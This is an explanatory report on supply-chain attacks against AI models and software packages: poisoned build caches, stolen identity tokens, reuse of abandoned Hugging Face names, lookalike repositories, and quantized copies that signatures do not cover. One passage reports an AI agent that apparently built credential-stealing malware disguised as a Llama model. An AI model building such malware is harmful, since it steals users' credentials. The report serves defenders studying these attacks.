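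LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images after the March attack. The signatures did not protect users on October 21, when the company's own release pipeline built, signed and published another credential-stealing version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. The company replaced its signing key two days later and moved to keyless signing in November.

Other packages carried similar malware in the spring. The Next Web reported that in April attackers hijacked a command-line tool from the password manager Bitwarden for 90 minutes, using code that targeted the credentials of AI coding tools. Days later, they compromised PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, for 42 minutes.

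Attackers can also use model repositories to steal credentials. On November 24, 2026, researchers at the software company JFrog reported a fake model on Hugging Face, named to look like a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), it contained a credential stealer instead of weights. If a user allowed the repository to run its own code, the stealer collected environment variables and any Kubernetes token from the server. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using a write token built into the malware.

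JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built the fake model. The agent also published its operator's credentials by testing the malware on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model, which appeared to target a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face gave no warning about this model, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

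The thief in this case used a new account, so a check for a specific trusted publisher's signature would have rejected the fake model. A server that only downloads models needs only a read token, which a thief could not use to replace anyone's weights. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking model-loading servers from uploading to Hugging Face, which would have stopped this malware from sending out what it stole.

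### Has anyone replaced a well-known model this way?

No attacker is publicly known to have used a stolen token to replace the weights of a well-known model. Lanyado created a new repository in Meta's organization, and HiddenLayer's researchers did not use the bot's token. The Spaces disclosure concerned access to secrets, not changes to models. In the malicious-model cases from May and November 2026, the attackers published under their own accounts. The LiteLLM attackers altered a software package.

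Attackers may have had easier options than altering a model's weights. A malicious package can run code and steal credentials as soon as someone installs or starts it. Altered weights in a safe file format can only change what the model outputs, and the attacker has to train a backdoor and then wait for someone to trigger it.

The lack of a public case is also weak evidence that nobody has done it. Few models carry signatures, a replaced weights file can look like a routine update, and users can't tell what has changed by reading the weights. HiddenLayer faced this problem with the conversion bot, which had made 42,657 contributions to repositories on the hub. One was to a Google image model with more than 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer saw no sign of tampering in that model, but could not say whether someone had already used the flaw to alter others.

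## How can a malicious release carry genuine provenance?

A malicious release carries genuine provenance when an attacker gets the real build pipeline to build or publish it. The provenance then names the right source, builder and workflow, because the release did come from them. Attackers did this to TanStack in May 2026, Red Hat in June and keyv in August. All three attacks involved software packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, rather than model weights. However, the attackers abused the same kinds of GitHub Actions jobs and identity tokens that Heron's laboratory uses to sign its model.

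### What a provenance record contains

Like an OMS signature, SLSA build provenance is an in-toto statement, but its predicate describes a build. The table shows the main fields, with invented values for Heron.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Names and digests of the output files | Heron, root digest c63b |
| Build type | The kind of build, which determines how to read the other fields | A GitHub Actions workflow |
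| External parameters | Inputs that somebody outside the platform can set | The laboratory's repository, release workflow and main branch |
| Resolved dependencies | Files that the build fetched, as far as the platform knows | The source revision |
| Builder | The platform that ran the build | GitHub's hosted machines |
| Run details | An identifier for the run, with start and finish times | Run 512, May 3 |

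SLSA tells users to treat the external parameters as untrusted and compare them with what they expect. The list of dependencies may be incomplete, even at SLSA's highest level. The provenance does not directly record traffic between the build and its cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. It also has no standard field for whether the run succeeded.

The provenance record also has no field for its SLSA level. The level depends entirely on the builder, so a user has to check documentation or an assessment to find out which level the named builder achieves.

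### What the three build levels require

The levels differ in who produces the provenance and how hard it is to fake, as SLSA's *Build* sets out.

| Level | Who produces the provenance | Main threat it addresses | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build process, with or without a signature | Mistakes | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build platform, which also signs it | Tampering after the build | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
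| 3 | A hardened platform that keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build | A flaw that most attackers could not exploit |

SLSA Level 2 requires the platform to have some protection against customers who tamper with the provenance, but sets no minimum strength for it. At Level 3, the platform itself has to generate or verify every required field except the names and digests of the output files, which the build's own steps may supply.

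Level 3 also requires isolation, even between two builds of the same project. These rules matter most for the attacks of 2026:

- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- A build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output has to be the same with or without the cache.
- A build must not be able to leave anything behind that affects a later build, so each one starts in a fresh environment.

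Builds that run at the same time must not influence each other, and the platform must not let anyone influence a build remotely unless the provenance records it.

The slide deck *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggests a practical test: can an attacker who fully controls a build job still produce a trusted attestation? They can if the job does its own signing, because code running in the job can sign any file.

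Even a platform that passes this test does not stop a producer from building something dangerous, deliberately or by accident. SLSA describes Level 3 as ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

### How outside code reached TanStack's release job

TanStack is an open-source project that publishes JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Its release job used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts uploads from a named workflow that presents an identity token. The job therefore needed no long-lived npm token that a thief could steal. Tanner Linsley reconstructed the attack in the project's postmortem, which traeai's *Postmortem* reprints.

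On May 10, 2026, the attacker made a copy of TanStack's repository, as anyone on GitHub can, and the next morning opened a pull request from it. One of TanStack's workflows measured how much a proposed change would add to the size of its libraries. It ran the proposed code as if it belonged to the main repository, without waiting for a maintainer to approve a first-time contributor. Another workflow, which used a safer trigger, did wait for a maintainer's approval and never received it.

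The size-check job had read-only permissions, meant to contain untrusted code, but they did not cover the build cache. The attacker's code placed altered components in the cache under the label that the release job would later look up. Two minutes after the size-check job saved the cache, the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, but the altered cache remained.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the altered components, and the attacker's code ran inside it, copied the job's identity token from the machine's memory and used the token to upload packages directly to npm. The project's tests failed, so the job skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code did not need that step. A second merge had started another run, which restored the same cache with the same result. Within six minutes, npm had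 accepted 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory, confirms that the attacker did not steal an npm token or change the release workflow. According to the postmortem, the attack needed all three of these weaknesses: a workflow that ran outsiders' code, a cache shared between untrusted and trusted jobs, and a token that the build's steps could access. None was new. A researcher had documented the cache problem in 2024, and the attacker reused a published script to read the token.

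Anyone who installed one of the packages also ran malware that collected credentials and used them to infect other packages the victim maintained. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, according to the SLSA project's analysis.

The compromised packages included those that developers use to call Mistral AI's models from their own programs. Mistral (2026) found that an infected developer device was involved and reported no impact on its infrastructure. The malicious versions were available for about three hours on each of two registries, npm and PyPI. The npm versions could not run their malware because a file was missing, but the PyPI version collected credentials as soon as a program on a Linux machine imported it. Mistral's advisory covers these packages and does not report any change to its models.

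### Did the packages have Level 3 provenance?

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. Kurmi called the malware the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. Several other reports also claimed that the provenance was Level 3.

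The SLSA project accepts that the attestations were cryptographically valid and indistinguishable from those on TanStack's normal releases. But it disputes their SLSA level, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation. The attack broke all three isolation rules listed above. One run altered a cache that another used, the build could reach the identity that signs provenance, and the attacker's code persisted from one run to the next. The project says a Level 3 platform would have blocked the cache attack.

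SLSA classifies the TanStack build correctly. Its cache rule predates the attack, since the same wording appears in *Producing artifacts*, part of an earlier version of the standard. GitHub offers a route to Level 3, but developers have to call a shared workflow that does the building for them. TanStack's provenance named the project's own release workflow instead of a shared one.

The mistake was easy to make. The level depends on the builder, and a user who looked only at the provenance file would have found a valid signature and an unfamiliar web address for GitHub's hosted machines. If a security company could mistake that for Level 3, many people relying on npm's provenance probably could too. The correction did not protect anyone who had taken a valid attestation as a sign of a safe build.

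Level 3 would also have blocked only one way into the release job. Its isolation rules exclude outside influence that the build did not initiate, but they allow a build to download tools and components. In the LiteLLM attack, the build job itself downloaded and ran the compromised scanner. If a tool like that altered the output of a Level 3 build, the platform would presumably still issue genuine Level 3 provenance, which might not list the tool as a dependency.

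Isolating signing from the build also does little for users who never check provenance. If TanStack had moved its signing out of the build job but left that job able to publish to npm, the attacker could still have uploaded the packages, but without Level 3 provenance. A registry or user that required such provenance would have refused them, while everyone else would still have installed them.

SLSA also acknowledges that GitHub's route to Level 3 requires users to trust whoever controls the shared workflow, instead of trusting each developer's workflow.

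Kurmi's analysis raises doubt even about Level 2, which requires the platform to generate the provenance. It describes malware that uses a stolen token to get a certificate from Fulcio and then writes the provenance statement itself. Fulcio would then have confirmed only the job's identity, and the attacker could have chosen the rest of the content. SLSA's analysis is ambiguous on this point. It describes Level 2 platforms as signing from their own control systems, but also as generating provenance within the build's trust context. In the TanStack case, who wrote the provenance made no practical difference, because the true details were already what users expected to see.

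### When the attacker changes the source

The attackers in the other two cases had no need for a poisoned cache, because they could change the source code itself.

On May 29, 2026, a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code compromised a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's repositories. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that the attacker used the account to push unauthorized changes, which led to malicious versions of 32 packages. The security company Aikido counted 96 malicious versions, according to Linuxiac's *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*. Red Hat found no product that it had built or shipped with these versions.

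Accounts differ on how the attacker used the pipeline. getcommit.dev's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised* reports that the attacker triggered Red Hat's existing pipeline, which built the malicious code and attested to it. Hackread's *Miasma Malware Hits 32 Red Hat Packages via Compromised GitHub Account*, which draws on research by the security company Wiz, reports that the attacker added a small new workflow that requested identity tokens and published the packages. Corgea also reports added workflows.

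The difference matters for verification policies. A rule that accepted any workflow in Red Hat's repositories would have passed the packages on either account. If the workflow was new, a rule that required the usual workflow file might have caught them, unless the attacker gave the new file the same name. All these accounts agree that the attacker pushed changes outside the repositories' normal history, so a rule that also required builds from the main branch might have helped.

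On August 4, 2026, an attacker added malicious files to the source repository of keyv, a small storage library that many other packages depend on. The project's legitimate workflow then built, attested and published them as version 6.0.0. npm had recorded about 620 million downloads of keyv in the month before the attack. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) traces the attack to a maintainer's compromised GitHub account and reports that the malware spread to over 400 packages.

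A genuine GitHub "verified" badge also misled people in this attack. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found the badge on one of the malicious changes, which named GitHub's own automation account as its author. The badge showed that GitHub had signed the change, not that the maintainer had approved it.

| | TanStack | Red Hat | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controlled first | Only a copy of the repository | An account with access to the source | A maintainer's account |
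| Where the malicious code entered | The shared build cache | The source repositories | The source repository |
| Did the provenance name the right repository? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would Level 3 isolation have blocked this route? | Yes | No | No |

Level 3 would have helped TanStack because the source was clean and the malicious code came from outside it, so an isolated build would have produced clean packages. With keyv, the source itself was malicious, so an isolated build would still have produced a malicious package, with accurate provenance. OSV's malicious-package record, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), states that provenance attests to the integrity of the build, not of the source. Catching the keyv release would have required a check on the source change, such as a signed record that a second person had reviewed it.

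Two later fixes by GitHub apply to the TanStack route. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching source code to block the most common unsafe ways of running outsiders' code in a trusted workflow. A workflow that fetches the code by another method, or starts from a different kind of event, can still be vulnerable. Eight days later, GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, some risk remains for companies running GitHub on their own servers without the same restriction, and for publishing jobs that restore a changeable cache. Neither fix would have stopped someone who had taken over a maintainer's account.

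### Expected builders and failed runs

Besides checking that provenance exists, a user can apply an "expected builder" rule, which accepts a package only if its provenance lists a particular builder, repository and workflow. This rule rejects packages that a thief uploads without using the pipeline, as in the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, and packages that an impostor builds from a different repository.

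The rule would have passed TanStack's malicious packages. The provenance that Kurmi published lists GitHub's hosted machines, TanStack's main repository, its release workflow and the main branch. All of these were correct, so a stricter rule about the same fields would not have helped.

Both runs ended in failure because their tests failed, yet npm received new packages from them. A release job that fails its tests should not publish anything, so this was a strong sign of trouble. SLSA points out that standard verification tools do not check how a run ended, and that an alert on publishing from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

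A provenance field for the run's outcome would not have solved this, because the packages were published before the outcome existed. By the postmortem's timeline, npm received the first batch eight seconds before the first run ended and the second batch six seconds before the second run ended. A monitor has to take the run identifier from the provenance and look up the result afterwards.

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. It learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first upload, and maintainers began to respond ten minutes later. An alert at the end of the first run would have let them start about 40 minutes earlier. SLSA suggests that an alert could have shortened users' exposure by hours, but this seems optimistic. Much of the later delay occurred because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had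 to wait for npm's staff to remove most of the files. The first alert would still have come more than five minutes before the second batch, which is enough time for an automated system to suspend publishing, though little for a person.

The postmortem describes the failed tests as lucky. If the malware had not broken them, both runs might have ended normally and the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. A more robust alert would compare every new version in the registry with the log of the job's publishing step. At TanStack, that step never ran. An attacker who changed the source, as with keyv, could still pass this comparison because the normal publishing step would publish the malicious version.

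To detect such attacks, operators have to look for changes in a project's usual practices. getcommit.dev, which is developing a product for this kind of monitoring, lists several signs in the Red Hat case. All 32 packages published new versions within three hours, nobody had reviewed the changes, and the packages had a new script that ran on installation. The site's scores for ten of the packages, based on features such as age and number of publishers, ranged from 65 to 83 and did not indicate an attack.

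### What carries over to models

Suppose an attacker gets code into Heron's release job through a poisoned cache. The code could edit the chat template just before the job signs the model, or take the job's identity token and sign a different set of files. Either way, Fulcio would issue a certificate naming the laboratory's release workflow. The bank's verifier requires that workflow and GitHub as the issuer, so it would accept the altered model.

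The laboratory can make this harder by splitting the job in two. The first job prepares the model and has no permission to request identity tokens. The second job runs no project code, restores no cache, and signs the digests it receives after the tests have passed. An attacker in the first job could still alter Heron before signing, but could not sign other files at will or publish after a failed test.

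Caches are harder to control in model pipelines because they hold more than software components. A pipeline may also reuse a base model, a processed dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), and each can change the final weights. The laboratory could test SLSA's cache rule on a package by building it with and without the cache and comparing the results. But repeating a long training run is expensive, and the second run may produce different weights even without interference. It is more practical to check the digest of every cached file before using it, as long as the expected digests are stored where untrusted jobs cannot change them.

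Training may also take place outside the system that the provenance describes. A GitHub job might send the training to the laboratory's own graphics processors and then package Heron. SLSA explicitly allows a Level 3 build to call on a remote service outside the platform's trust boundary, so the packaging job could qualify for Level 3 even if an intruder had controlled the training machines. To know what the level covers, the bank has to ask where the weights came from before the recorded build began.

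The warning signs may also be weaker for a model. TanStack's tests failed because the malware interfered with them, whereas a backdoored model could pass every test that did not contain the trigger. Snyk found the malicious part of keyv by comparing the release with the previous candidate, which differed in only three files. A similar comparison would expose an edit to Heron's template or configuration. But if the laboratory retrains Heron for a new version, most of the weights change, and a list of changed files would show the same single entry for a legitimate update and a poisoned one.

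## How can an approved name come to mean a different model?

An approved name can come to mean a different model when the model's owner gives up their account and someone else registers the same account name. The new account owner can then publish any files under the full name that users already trust, without stealing a credential or accessing the build pipeline.

### How a hub finds the files for a name

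A model's full name on Hugging Face combines the author's account name and the model's name. If Heron's laboratory has an account called Northlake, the full name is Northlake/Heron. Only one Northlake account can exist at a time, but any other account can also publish a model called Heron.

When a program requests Northlake/Heron without pinning a revision, the hub looks up the Northlake account, finds its repository called Heron and serves the latest files. The hub uses its current records at each step, and the request does not specify who owned the account when the bank approved the model.

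If the laboratory deletes its account, requests for Northlake/Heron fail with a "not found" error and the name Northlake becomes available again. Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that anyone could register such a name, upload a model under the old model's name and receive the requests meant for the original.

A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose a company called Southmere buys the laboratory, moves Heron to its own account and deletes the Northlake account. The hub redirects requests for Northlake/Heron to Southmere/Heron, so the bank's programs keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. If an attacker then registers Northlake and creates a new Heron there, the hub sends those requests to the attacker's repository instead of Southmere's.

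| Stage | What a request for Northlake/Heron returns | What the bank notices |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory owns the account | The laboratory's model | Nothing |
| The laboratory deletes the account and the model | An error | An outage |
| The laboratory transfers the model, then deletes the account | The laboratory's model, through a redirect | Nothing |
| An attacker registers the account name and creates a new Heron | The attacker's model | Nothing, or the end of the outage |

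Hugging Face has a legitimate reason to let new repositories override redirects, because owners sometimes want to reuse their old names. In the company's forum thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos had reused an old name but kept landing on the renamed repository instead of the new one. A reply attributed this to the browser's cache and mentioned a change that should fix the problem.

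Anyone with an ordinary account can register an abandoned name, but moving a model between organizations requires permissions in both. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, the user must be an administrator of the source and have at least write permission in the destination.

### How Unit 42 took over names in two cloud catalogs

Unit 42 looked for abandoned names in the model catalogs that cloud companies offer customers. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, lets customers deploy some Hugging Face models directly. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. The researchers found several models that still had the check mark although their authors had deleted their accounts.

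Unit 42 researchers registered one of the abandoned names, recreated the model under its old title and added code to connect back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the code gave them control inside the container running the model. Unit 42 describes this container as dedicated and limited in scope, and does not report reaching other customers' systems.

The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the deployed service that answers requests to the model. They call this an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. An attacker's further access would presumably depend on the permissions the customer had given the endpoint. The researchers removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

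Google's check mark remained beside the name after the original model had gone. A deployment allowlist that stores only names has the same weakness.

Unit 42 also searched GitHub for code that downloads models from Hugging Face, and tested whether the model authors' names were free to register. It found thousands of vulnerable projects, some of them popular. The names appeared in default settings and example notebooks as well as in the main code. The finding shows that the mistake is common, but Unit 42 gives no exact count and does not estimate how many people run the affected code, so the number of systems an attacker could reach is unclear. Kaggle also offered several models whose authors' names could be reused, which exposed people who never use Hugging Face directly.

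Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared. It marks them as unverified, which prevents customers from deploying them. An attacker who registered an abandoned name before the next scan might still avoid detection, because the author would appear to exist again and a scan that looked only for missing authors would not flag the model.

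Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a change only at Google. Unit 42 warned that the risk remained for anyone who requests models by name alone. It reported no criminal use of the method.

### Does Hugging Face still allow reuse?

Hugging Face does not appear to have published a rule on names that their owners have given up. In mid-2026, a user in the forum thread *How to change your username* found no statement in the company's documentation or past replies on whether an organization's old name keeps redirecting after a change, or for how long. In its documentation, the company promises redirects only when an owner renames or transfers an individual repository. Unit 42's 2025 test is still the best direct evidence on deleted accounts, so operators should assume that strangers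 can still register the names of those accounts.

Hugging Face's forum replies show part of how it handles account names. In *Claiming inactive username*, an undated thread, it said that it neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names, so an author who has merely stopped publishing keeps the name. But renaming an account can free its old name. When a user called MaxwellMeyer wanted to give an organization the name of a personal account, Hugging Face renamed the personal account, which made the old name available.

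When somebody deletes an account, GitHub permanently retires the full name of any public container image with more than 5,000 downloads, according to GitHub's *Deleting an organization account*. A similar rule for models would protect the best-known names, but not the name of a little-used model that matters to one bank.

GitHub also does not redirect calls to a reusable build step (an "action") after its owner renames the repository. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns that any workflow using the action will fail. The failure is inconvenient, but it forces people to update the name while the original owner can still tell them where the action went.

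### When a folder name becomes a hub name

Some risky names never had an owner on the hub. Hugging Face's software for loading models accepts either a hub name or the path to a folder on the user's computer, and "checkpoints/heron" could be either. If the folder is missing, the software may look on the hub for an account called "checkpoints". The code works for a developer who has the folder, but a colleague who copies only the code could download a model that a stranger uploaded under that name.

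The security company Checkmarx found this fault in sample code from a Fortune 500 company, which fixed it within a day. The researchers registered "checkpoints" and several other common folder names to keep attackers from using them, according to Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion*. Other people already held names such as "output" and "tmp", but Checkmarx found no malicious activity. Developers can prevent the mix-up with a setting that restricts loading to local files. Hugging Face's security team also recommends that large organizations limit downloads to an allowlist of approved models.

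AI coding assistants may also suggest model names that nobody owns. For ordinary software packages, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 104 nonexistent names that all five tested models generated.

### New names that look official

An impersonator registers a new name that people might mistake for the approved one. Pinning a revision doesn't protect a user who makes this mistake, because they would be pinning the impersonator's files.

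In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text, under the name openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a fake version soon appeared as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a description copied from the original. The fake version added an instruction to run a program that installed credential-stealing malware on Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) also identified six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious program, most of them named after well-known models. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

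An attacker can also impersonate a whole organization. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, records a 2023 exercise in which the security researcher threlfall_hax created Hugging Face organizations in the names of real companies. Employees of those companies mistook the organizations for official accounts, asked to join and uploaded models. The researcher could then replace those models, and showed that malware inside a model could give an attacker access to the company's systems.

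The researcher later explained why this worked so well. Anyone could create an organization under any unclaimed name, and Hugging Face sent the invitation emails, which made them look official (5stars217 (2024), in *Practicalities of Malicious Models*). The employees also supplied genuine models, so the attacker did not have to make a convincing fake. The researcher proposed requiring an organization's founders to have an email address at the matching web domain.

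Hugging Face offers verification to organizations that prove control of a web domain, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 3.19% of organizations were verified. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* pointed out that users can easily overlook a missing badge on the website, and that a program downloading the model could not check whether the organization was verified.

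A missing badge is also poor evidence of fraud, since an authentic project may not control its own name. In May 2025, a contributor to Debian, a widely used version of Linux, could not join the existing "debian" organization on Hugging Face and concluded that it was not linked to the project's web domain. The contributor set up a temporary organization under the less official-looking name "DebianOrg" and began the process of claiming "debian" (Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*).

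Automated searches for similar names produce many false alarms. *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the names of about a million models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 suspicious lookalikes. Only 10.4% of these had harmful or suspicious characteristics beyond the name. Among 127,011 organizations, 302 had lookalike names, and 4.8% of those showed clear malicious intent.

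In ordinary package registries, a slightly altered name can be a warning sign, but *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that such changes are part of the normal naming convention for models. This makes model names hard to screen, because a malicious model that follows the convention can look like another variant of a popular release.

### What are downloads and likes worth?

Download counts and likes are weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can fake both. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of auto-generated accounts, such as a first and last name followed by digits.

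The download figure counts requests for files, and one script can make many requests, so the figure does not measure how many people were harmed. The inflated numbers may still have helped the attacker reach real victims by moving the repository up the list.

Even genuine download and like counts can mislead after a change of owner, because Hugging Face keeps them when somebody renames or transfers a repository. A model may therefore have earned its popularity under an earlier publisher. A low count on a supposedly long-used model can be a slightly better clue. Unit 42's screenshot of the model it recreated shows no likes, which would be odd for a model that had been in use for years. However, an automated deployment does not check likes, and an attacker can add them.

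### The same request by name, revision and digest

Suppose an attacker has registered Northlake after the laboratory left and published a version of Heron with altered weights. The original weights have the digest 4f1a, and the altered weights have the digest 8d26. The bank starts Heron on a new machine that has no saved copy of the model.

| How the bank requests Heron | Result before the takeover | Result after the takeover |
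|---|---|---|
| By name | Original model | Attacker's model |
| By name and the tag "v1.0" | Original model | Attacker's model if the attacker has created that tag, otherwise an error |
| By name and full revision hash | Original model | An error, or the original model if the attacker has copied the repository's history |
| By name, with a check against saved digests | Original model, accepted | Attacker's model, rejected |
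| By digest, from the bank's own storage | Original model | Original model |

A full revision hash protects the bank because Git computes it from the revision's contents and history, so the attacker cannot feasibly give altered weights the same hash. If the attacker copied the old history into the new repository, that would only make the original files available again under that hash.

If the bank downloads files by revision hash, it relies on the hub to send the files that belong to that revision. The bank can check the files itself by comparing their digests on its own machine. This works even if an attacker controls the hub, but only if the bank saved the digests of all three files before the takeover.

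Digests also remain useful when a model moves. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes several ways to duplicate a repository, with or without its Git history. A duplicate without that history would not contain the revision the bank pinned, but the digests of unchanged files would still match.

An operator can look for names at risk before anyone takes them over. Unit 42 recommends scanning code for model names, including those in comments and default settings. For each name, the operator can check whether the author's account still exists and whether the hub redirects the request to a different author. If Northlake/Heron redirects to Southmere/Heron, the bank should confirm the move with the laboratory and change the name in its code.

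### What pinning costs

A pinned model no longer receives fixes automatically. If the laboratory corrects a fault in Heron's chat template, users who request the model by name get the correction with their next download, but the bank keeps the faulty template until somebody changes the pin. With dozens of models, updating pins becomes regular work, and a neglected pin can leave a known fault in use for months. The bank can reduce the delay with a scheduled job that reports new revisions without loading them, so that its engineers can test each one before changing the pin.

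Pinning also does not keep the files available. If the laboratory deletes its account, a new machine that requests the pinned revision gets an error. Unit 42 advises organizations with sensitive systems to scan and verify a model, then copy it to storage they control. Each version of a large model that the bank keeps can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but Heron would still start if its original repository disappeared.

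## Does the signature cover the model that actually runs?

A laboratory's signature often does not cover the model a user runs. The laboratory signs the files it released, but many people run a compressed copy that someone else made from them. People who run the signed weights may combine them with an unsigned template or program. An intruder can also change a model in memory after it has passed every check.

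### How quantization produces a different file

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a little over a quarter of that at 4 bits. Many quantized models come in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. Ollama, a popular tool for downloading and running models, is built on llama.cpp.

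The quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks. For each block it stores a scale, and for each weight a small whole number called a code. When the model runs, the software multiplies each code by its block's scale to get an approximate weight. The table shows three invented weights under two possible scales.

| Original weight | Scale 0.020 | Scale 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | Code 7, giving 0.140 | Code 7, giving 0.147 |
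| −0.052 | Code −3, giving −0.060 | Code −2, giving −0.042 |
| 0.081 | Code 4, giving 0.080 | Code 4, giving 0.084 |

The program searches for the scale with the smallest rounding error, which here is 0.020. It may also use an importance matrix, a table of statistics from running the model on sample text, to decide which errors matter most. As the second row shows, a slightly different scale can change the codes and therefore the file's digest.

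The laboratory's signature therefore does not match the compressed file, which the laboratory often has no part in making. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) reports that registry operators or community volunteers produce these conversions.

### What the volunteer's signature proves

Suppose a volunteer downloads Heron, checks the laboratory's signature, compresses the model to 4 bits and signs the result. The bank can verify the volunteer's signature, which proves that the file came from the volunteer but not that it is a faithful copy of Heron. The signature would still verify if the volunteer had also edited some weights to plant a backdoor. Nothing connects the volunteer's signature to the laboratory's signature on the original.

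Cisco's toolkit for comparing models would not settle whether the running model is the one that was signed. According to Help Net Security, the toolkit relies partly on features of the weights that survive fine-tuning. A copy of Heron with a few harmful edits should therefore still register as a relative of the original.

To check that the volunteer's file is faithful to the original model, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the two files. This check, called re-derivation, gives a clear answer only if honest runs of the same quantization produce identical bytes.

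### What 198 popular repositories disclose

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai measured how many published files an outsider could re-derive. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers, and they examined one representative file from each. To pass, a repository had to disclose four things:

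- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantizing program
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, such as the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings behind the quantizing program

None of the 198 passed, because none recorded its build environment. Of these, 148 lacked only the record of version and environment.

GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, the pages that describe each model. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting.

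The build environment matters because the compiler usually determines how a program rounds. To calculate a × b + c, a program can round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The two results sometimes differ very slightly. When two scales are almost equally good, that difference can change which one the program picks.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on two common types of processor. With default settings, the files differed in three of the four formats. When they turned off floating-point contraction, the single-rounding method, the files matched in all four. The change had no measurable effect on the model's quality, but llama.cpp had not made it the default by September 2026.

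### Reproducing eight files

The result of zero out of 198 measures what publishers disclose. Someone who guesses the missing settings may still be able to reproduce a file, so Liu and Tsai tried this on four of the repositories, with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. All four belonged to bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository included full-precision weights and an importance matrix, and its card named the llama.cpp release.

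| Information used | Files reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| The disclosed inputs and the standard preset | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing settings, on an x86 processor | 7 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing settings, on an arm64 processor | 5 of 8 |

One missing setting was floating-point contraction. The other was the recipe that gives the format of each tensor (an array of weights). A label such as "Q4_K_M" names a standard mix of formats, but the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than that mix does. A verifier can read the actual recipe from the finished file.

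The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp release, whose output also depended on the processor features of the machine that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none matched. The two additional failures on arm64 were harmless because one tensor in each file stored its zeros as different bytes, which doesn't change their value.

A verifier also needs the publisher's own importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recomputed the matrix from the sample text the publisher had linked, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's. The differences were tiny, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

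The seven matches are good evidence that the publisher quantized those models honestly. But they only cover the step from the publisher's own full-precision GGUF file, which is itself a conversion of the developer's release. Liu and Tsai reproduced that earlier conversion for only one repository. The bank would have to check both the conversion and the quantization to connect a compressed Heron to the laboratory's signature.

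### How much tampering can honest variation hide?

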